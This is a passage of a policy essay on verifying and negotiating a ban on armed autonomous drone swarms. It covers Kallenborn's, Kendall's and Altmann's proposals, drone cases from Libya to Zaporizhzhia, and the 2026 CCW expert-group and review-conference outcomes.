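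A rough standard might be enough for condemning an attack after it happened, but an army needs a more precise one to know how many drones it may buy. In his Modern War Institute article, Kallenborn says states probably can't set an exact threshold for when the use of a swarm justifies military intervention. He says sending 10,000 drones against civilians might justify it, while sending two against a military base in an ongoing war probably would not. Most people could agree on those cases without an exact threshold.

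Vague weapon categories have caused treaty disputes before. The 2024 CNTR Monitor, a German arms-control publication, describes one over the now-defunct treaty between the United States and Russia on intermediate-range missiles. Russia argued that American combat drones were similar enough to cruise missiles to be banned under the treaty. The United States replied that drones, unlike cruise missiles, return after a mission. Many attack drones are now built to crash into their targets, so that distinction would no longer separate all drones from missiles.

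Cox would sort weapons by four technical features instead of one score: their purpose, how autonomously they can work in each mode, what the autonomy contributes, and how engineers programmed it. This describes a weapon better than a count of drones does, but two of the features depend on the software, which outsiders can't see.

### Checking for a human decision

Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force Secretary, thinks this makes any ban unenforceable. In the book excerpt *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons* (2026), he writes that a modern weapon may find a target, work out the enemy's intentions and plan the attack by itself, with a person making only the final decision to fire. That decision closes a switch, usually a digital one, and a state could cheat simply by letting the software close the switch too. To prevent this, inspectors would need detailed designs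 of the weapons and extremely intrusive access, which Kendall says no country would grant.

This objection applies to a comprehensive ban at least as much as to Kallenborn's. It also matters politically, because a US treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and doubts about verification were a major issue when the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. Altmann (2024) recalls this history in *Verification Is Possible* and adds that opponents of arms control have sometimes used verification as a pretext.

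Altmann, a physicist who studies disarmament, agrees with Kendall that inspectors can't establish in advance that an armed drone is unable to attack by itself. Even if a state let them read the code, it could upload a different version after they left. A ban on all armed drones would be easier to verify, because inspectors can see bomb bays and the fittings that hold weapons under a wing. But around 40 countries already have armed drones and won't give them up soon. That leaves looking for evidence of autonomy when a state uses or tests the weapon.

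**The size of the swarm.** In 2020 Kallenborn suggested that researchers work out how large a swarm can become before human control is virtually impossible. Observers could then treat any larger swarm as autonomous. Suppose 600 drones attacked 600 different targets within a minute, and the army had 20 operators. Each operator would have to approve 30 attacks, or one every two seconds, which is too little time to judge whether a target is lawful.

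This method works best on the weapons that Kallenborn most wants to ban, and it doesn't require inspecting code. It would also help with the divided swarm, because four groups together need as many human decisions as one undivided swarm. Altmann likewise counts an attack by many independent sub-swarms as a warning sign if it would take an unrealistic number of operators. But the method would miss a small swarm or a single autonomous drone. It could also produce false alarms, because hundreds of drones can follow preprogrammed routes. Observers would have to check whether the drones reacted to events that nobody could have planned for.

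The treaty would also have to define control. IPRI (2025), a Pakistani think tank, describes one model of oversight in which operators can halt a swarm within three seconds when signals are strong, and a more realistic one that allows up to thirty seconds when signals are weak. If being able to stop an attack counted as sufficient control, a huge swarm could comply with the treaty, so its size alone would not prove a violation.

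**Secure records.** Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud proposed in 2013 that states record every attack by an uncrewed weapon and prove later that a person controlled it. The system would work like this:

1. A "black box" at the control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the names of the operator and the responsible commander. Another on the weapon records when it fired.
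2. A computer turns each record into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
3. Right after the attack, the control station sends its code to the weapon, which stores it. This shows that the two were in contact, and the times show that the operator's command came first.
4. An international organisation collects the codes but leaves the records with the state, so it learns nothing useful to an enemy.
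5. Months later, it asks for the records of some attacks, chosen at random or because of a suspicion. It calculates the codes again and checks that they match.

The records would expose a state that invented a human decision afterwards or edited the video. They would also partly answer Kendall's objection, because a hidden ability to fire autonomously would matter only if the state used it, and each use would leave an attack without a proper record. But a matching code proves only that nobody has changed the record since it was made. It can't show that the operator thought about the target rather than approving whatever the software suggested. It also wouldn't reveal an attack by a secret drone with no black box, so inspectors would still need witnesses, wreckage or other evidence of the attack.

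Drones that destroy themselves when they attack are another problem, because they would have to send their data to the control station first, leaving the state with both records. Altmann accepts that this case needs separate rules and that how states might cheat still needs research. He expects the equipment to cost little compared with the weapons. The military drawback could be greater, because the scheme assumes a working link between the weapon and its operator, and one of the main reasons for autonomy is to keep fighting when the enemy jams that link.

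*Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) proposes forensic examination of drones that crash or that defenders shoot down. Armies that use drones in large numbers lose many of them, so there should be plenty of wreckage. Investigators could recover flight logs and video, trace the components and reconstruct how the hardware and software worked. This method requires no cooperation from the state that launched the drone.

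If the drone had no means of receiving commands, that would be strong evidence that it worked autonomously. Kallenborn would treat the lack of a specialised AI chip as strong evidence that it did not, but this inference is weaker than he suggests. He notes in the same article that hobbyists with basic programming skills have built autonomous paintball turrets, and a weapon that homes in on radar doesn't need to recognise images. The lack of a chip is stronger evidence against autonomy in drones that search for people by sight.

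The hardest case is a drone with both a receiver and an AI chip. It could have waited for a person's approval or chosen the target itself, and investigators might be able to tell which only from its software or logs. This is the kind of cheating that Kendall describes. Military drones may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves. Kallenborn therefore suggests combining forensics with other evidence, such as intercepted orders, military training and reactions too fast for a human operator.

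Together these methods could make it risky to use a banned swarm repeatedly, but none would reliably reveal one before its first attack. That is a serious weakness when one attack might kill thousands of people. Inspectors can look for a nuclear weapons programme by searching for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, but the drones in an illegal swarm may look identical to legal ones.

Kendall would abandon a ban and hold people responsible for what their weapons do. Designers, testers, commanders and political leaders would all have a duty to ensure that a weapon complied with the laws of war, and an official might have to certify it, much as regulators certify aircraft. This avoids the need to prove who closed the switch. But as Cox explains, the law judges whether an attack was proportionate by the civilian harm expected, not the harm that occurred. A commander who honestly expected a swarm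 to work properly might not have broken that rule even if it killed a crowd. Kendall suggests stricter standards for autonomous weapons, including liability without proof of fault in some cases, but states would have to agree on those too.

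## From 2021 to November 2026: autonomous drones in war and the treaty talks

In 2020 Kallenborn knew of no attack on people by a true drone swarm. Four later cases come closer to the weapon he most wanted to ban, an armed, fully autonomous drone swarm (AFADS), but none clearly qualifies.

| Case | Did software choose the targets? | Did the drones communicate? | Drones | Casualties | AFADS? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
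| Libya, 2020 | Disputed | No evidence of it | Unknown | None confirmed from an autonomous attack | Not shown |
| Gaza, 2021 | Not shown | Reportedly | Not published | No separate count | Not shown |
| Near Bakhmut, 2024 | Yes, according to a drone maker | Unknown | 10 | At least two soldiers | Possibly |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Apparently, within a category people had set | Only one drone | 1 | Three civilians | No |

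In March 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with Libya's government in Tripoli had pursued retreating troops a year earlier with weapons that included the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter from the Turkish company STM. The panel said these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, but it didn't say that an autonomous attack had killed anyone. STM replied that the drone cannot attack unless an operator presses a button. Nothing in the panel's account suggests that the drones coordinated with one another.

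In May 2021 the Israeli military used a swarm of small drones in Gaza to locate, identify and attack Hamas fighters, according to New Scientist. The drones reportedly worked as a group, but public accounts don't show that software decided whom to attack.

The Ukrainian test near Bakhmut took place in 2024 and became public two years later, in a New Scientist report that the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) dates to 10 June 2026. Ukraine sent ten quadcopters towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Human-piloted drones then surveyed the area and found that the victims included "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

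The main evidence is a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who wants his country to relax its rules on autonomy. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, calls the ten drones a swarm but gives no sign that they exchanged information. If they did, they were a very small AFADS; otherwise, Kallenborn would call them drones en masse.

The Zaporizhzhia case has better physical evidence. Russian operators had programmed a drone the size of a small model aeroplane to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. It failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, forensic analysis showed that it had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. Kallenborn had recommended this kind of examination in 2025 as a way to verify a treaty,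 and here it seems to have worked. But his short list of banned weapons would not have covered the drone, because it flew alone.

### Scale and defences

Drones have killed huge numbers of people in Ukraine over several years without forming autonomous swarms. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, attributes 80 percent of the war's casualties to drone strikes. Most of the small drones responsible have a human pilot, who steers by radio or fibre-optic cable, and software takes over only for the last part of the attack. Kallenborn was right that human attention limits how many drones can attack together, but that limit hasn't stopped pilots from killing on this scale.

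Kallenborn's forecast, however, was about thousands of drones attacking at once. The largest group of reportedly autonomous drones in the four cases had ten members, compared with 10,000 in his example. The war has confirmed that drones are cheap and easy to produce in quantity, but it hasn't yet shown that anyone can coordinate a swarm of that size in combat.

Choussat writes that jamming, nets, guns, interceptor drones and other countermeasures stop 75 percent of some types of drone from reaching their targets. If the same share of a 10,000-drone swarm failed, 2,500 drones would still get through. This is only an illustration, since the figure comes from a heavily defended front and most towns have far fewer defences.

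Autonomy also makes jamming less effective, and jamming has been the most important defence in Ukraine. Armies can still shoot down an autonomous drone, but small drones are hard to distinguish from birds and clutter on radar, and the interceptor may cost more than the drone. Ukraine has hung nets over miles of road. Choussat doubts that nets or electromagnetic weapons could cover a whole city, partly because buildings shield drones from electromagnetic pulses.

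Choussat and Kallenborn disagree about deterrence. Kallenborn argued in his study that swarms are poor deterrents because an enemy might expect to stop them. Choussat expects weaker states to want them as deterrents, since they could threaten a city more predictably than chemical weapons and without the risk, posed by biological weapons, of disease spreading back to the attacker. Kallenborn's observation that civilians have almost no defences supports Choussat, because a government might be confident of protecting its air bases from a swarm and still fear for its cities. If Choussat is right, some states would lose more from a ban than Kallenborn assumed.

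### Telling civilians from soldiers

Kallenborn argued in 2020 that software could not reliably tell lawful targets from unlawful ones and might not be able to for a long time. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports him, though it comes from expert judgement and military practice rather than measured error rates.

Choussat thinks autonomous drones are advancing quickly but writes that distinguishing enemies from friends on a battlefield requires humans. Camouflage and decoys can fool the software, and a drone must also avoid its own side's troops. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is more sceptical. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC repeats the judgement from its December 2025 position paper that it can hardly imagine a realistic combat situation in which using autonomous weapons against people would not pose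 a significant risk of breaking the laws of war.

The Bakhmut test avoided the problem by having people choose an area and letting the drones attack what they found there. That may be defensible in a field that holds only enemy troops, but it would be a massacre in a town. Small Wars Journal describes the test as a one-off and reports that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. Kokhanovskyy's next project, a battery of 64 interceptor drones, also keeps a human for the last step. Ukraine is fighting for survival and has a strong reason to automate, yet it still officially requires a person to make the final decision. This suggests that armies can accept limits on autonomy even in wartime, although a government can drop its own rule much more easily than a treaty.

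The deaths in Zaporizhzhia only partly fit this debate. The drone was searching for fuel tanks and hit something on the way, so it apparently didn't mistake the civilians for soldiers. Better recognition of people could have prevented the deaths only if the drone had also been able to detect the danger to them and turn away.

### Mass killing without new technology

In July 2026, Choussat published an argument that drones for mass killing need little or no new technology. It starts from the fact that a drone's poor ability to tell civilians from combatants does not stop anyone who wants to kill civilians.

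Choussat argues that armies keep human pilots mainly because battlefields are difficult for autonomous drones. A military drone has to find a hidden enemy, avoid friendly troops and perhaps hit the weak point of an armoured vehicle. An attacker who wants to kill as many civilians as possible needs to do none of this. He quotes Ukraine's Azov brigade as saying that an attacker with no concern for civilians can "simply hit any target that moves". Since at least 2022, drones have been able to map the inside of buildings and find people there. Choussat concludes that the remaining step is to combine existing abilities in a small, cheap machine.

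That last step may be harder than he suggests. He describes no working system that does everything his scenario requires, and small drones have little energy to spare. He is also vague about timing, calling the technology "already—or very nearly—ready" but later allowing 5, 10 or 15 years before cheap swarms of thousands or more are universally available. The more cautious version is convincing because the remaining obstacles are mostly engineering and cost, and the swarms wouldn't need software that can judge whether a target is lawful.

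This strengthens Kallenborn's case that such weapons should be classed as weapons of mass destruction, but it exposes a gap in his definition. Choussat notes that getting drones to work together autonomously is especially difficult on a battlefield. A massacre would need much less coordination. Thousands of drones that each searched for victims independently could kill as many people as a swarm, but they would not be AFADS because they don't communicate with each other. To include them, a treaty would have to cover any large group of autonomous weapons used together, whether or not they exchange messages.

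Choussat is pessimistic about controlling the hardware because the parts are ordinary consumer goods and drones have many legitimate uses. He also complained that the UN had not even addressed how to define autonomy. Within seven weeks, the expert group in Geneva had agreed on a description of autonomous weapons.

### The expert group's text

At the CCW review conference in December 2021, the member states agreed only to keep talking. In 2023 they asked their expert group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said it spent 30 days in formal meetings on this between 2024 and 2026, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

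The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, combined prohibitions and restrictions. It would forbid states to use autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise unable to comply with the laws of war, or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. It would also forbid attacks on civilians. States could use other autonomous weapons under human judgement and control. They should, for example, limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon may carry out by itself, and be able to switch the weapon off in time.

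In the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Switzerland calls this a "two-tier approach". Like Kallenborn's proposal, it bans some autonomous weapons and regulates others, but it sorts them by whether they can comply with existing law, whereas he sorts them mainly by how much harm they could do. The December draft mentions neither swarms nor mass destruction. The limit on the number of attacks comes closest to his concern, but it is a recommendation and sets no figure.

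The text covers a wide range of weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the description depends on what a weapon can do, not what it was designed for. A drone that can select and attack targets by itself would count even if its operators normally flew it by remote control. The chair added that a weapon still counts if people set only a category of targets and leave it to choose among them. That seems to describe the Zaporizhzhia drone.

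The draft became weaker during 2026, and by July it no longer included a provision restricting autonomous weapons to military targets. The ICRC wanted a strict version of this rule, which would limit targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The limit on targets would have prohibited the attack in Zaporizhzhia, since a petrol station is not military by nature, and the ban would have prohibited the Bakhmut test. The draft contained neither rule when the group met for its final session on 31 August.

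Shortly before the end of that session, the chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing and related issues because states disagreed about whether it should say "shall" or "should". Further cuts followed on the last day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document in private. They removed requirements that humans review AI-identified military targets before an attack and that autonomous weapons be predictable and reliable.

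The group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The report still says that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped references to design and development, ethics, and the ability to explain and trace a weapon's decisions. None of the reported changes added anything about swarms or mass destruction.

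The text is therefore not a comprehensive ban. It is not binding, and much of it restates what the laws of war already forbid. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations and that human control did not mean constant direct control. Turkey also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

### The review conference of November 2026

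Supporters of a treaty hoped the review conference in Geneva would turn this text into a mandate for negotiations. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a plan by the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer for 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, leading to a draft protocol by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

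The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Support for a treaty nevertheless grew. In September, 76 states had backed negotiations, 70 of them members of the CCW. At the midpoint of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The CCW has 128 members and decides by consensus, so no majority could overrule Russia.

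*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night of the talks. The majority gave up its demand for a protocol, which would have been binding, and accepted "an instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the proposed wording was only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both had been removed, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

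The talks will continue until 2028, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. States have not decided whether the result will be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak agreement to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

### What the three military powers want

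Russia argued in September that existing law already covers these weapons, and it saw no convincing reason for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It accepted that humans must control the weapons but wanted each state to decide how. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, but gave no evidence in that statement.

The US position is less clear. The 2023 US directive requires "appropriate levels" of human judgement over the use of force. President Trump ordered a revision in June 2026, but the Pentagon had not released it by late September. American diplomats helped weaken the expert group's text, and Løvold holds both the United States and Russia responsible for the outcome in November. But the final objections he describes came from Russia, so it is unclear whether the United States alone would have blocked the two o'clock text.

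China has supported a ban so narrow that it might cover almost nothing. In a 2022 working paper for the expert group, it proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and described them by five characteristics: they are lethal, work without human control from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and change their own behaviour through learning. If a weapon needs all five to qualify, an army could keep a large anti-personnel swarm by giving it an off switch. In September 2026 China told the other states that it supported developing rules within the CCW and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept, but it did not name any weapon it wanted to ban.

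### Whether a narrower ban would have fared better

Kallenborn expected the major powers to block a comprehensive ban. In November they blocked progress on a much weaker text, which would have let navies keep their automatic guns and did not specifically prohibit drones that hunt soldiers. Russia rejected even a commitment to negotiate unspecified prohibitions. Its stated position also rules out a ban on AFADS alone, since that would still be a prohibition.

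This counts against the idea that narrowing the ban would be enough to win over the great powers, but it isn't a direct test. The proposals Løvold describes concerned the mandate and legal form of an agreement, and none offered a short list of forbidden weapons. A government might refuse open-ended negotiations because it fears the outcome, yet accept a ban on one weapon if the others were explicitly exempted. Kallenborn's advice to rule out a complete ban before talks begin addresses that fear. It might matter more to the United States, which has already made a national commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, than to Russia.

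Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate outside the CCW, as states did for the landmine convention that Kallenborn takes as a model. Russia would then have no veto. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that convention and might stay out of a new treaty too. The main reason to settle for a narrow ban is to bring those powers in, so if they stay out, the other states have less reason to limit the treaty to swarms.
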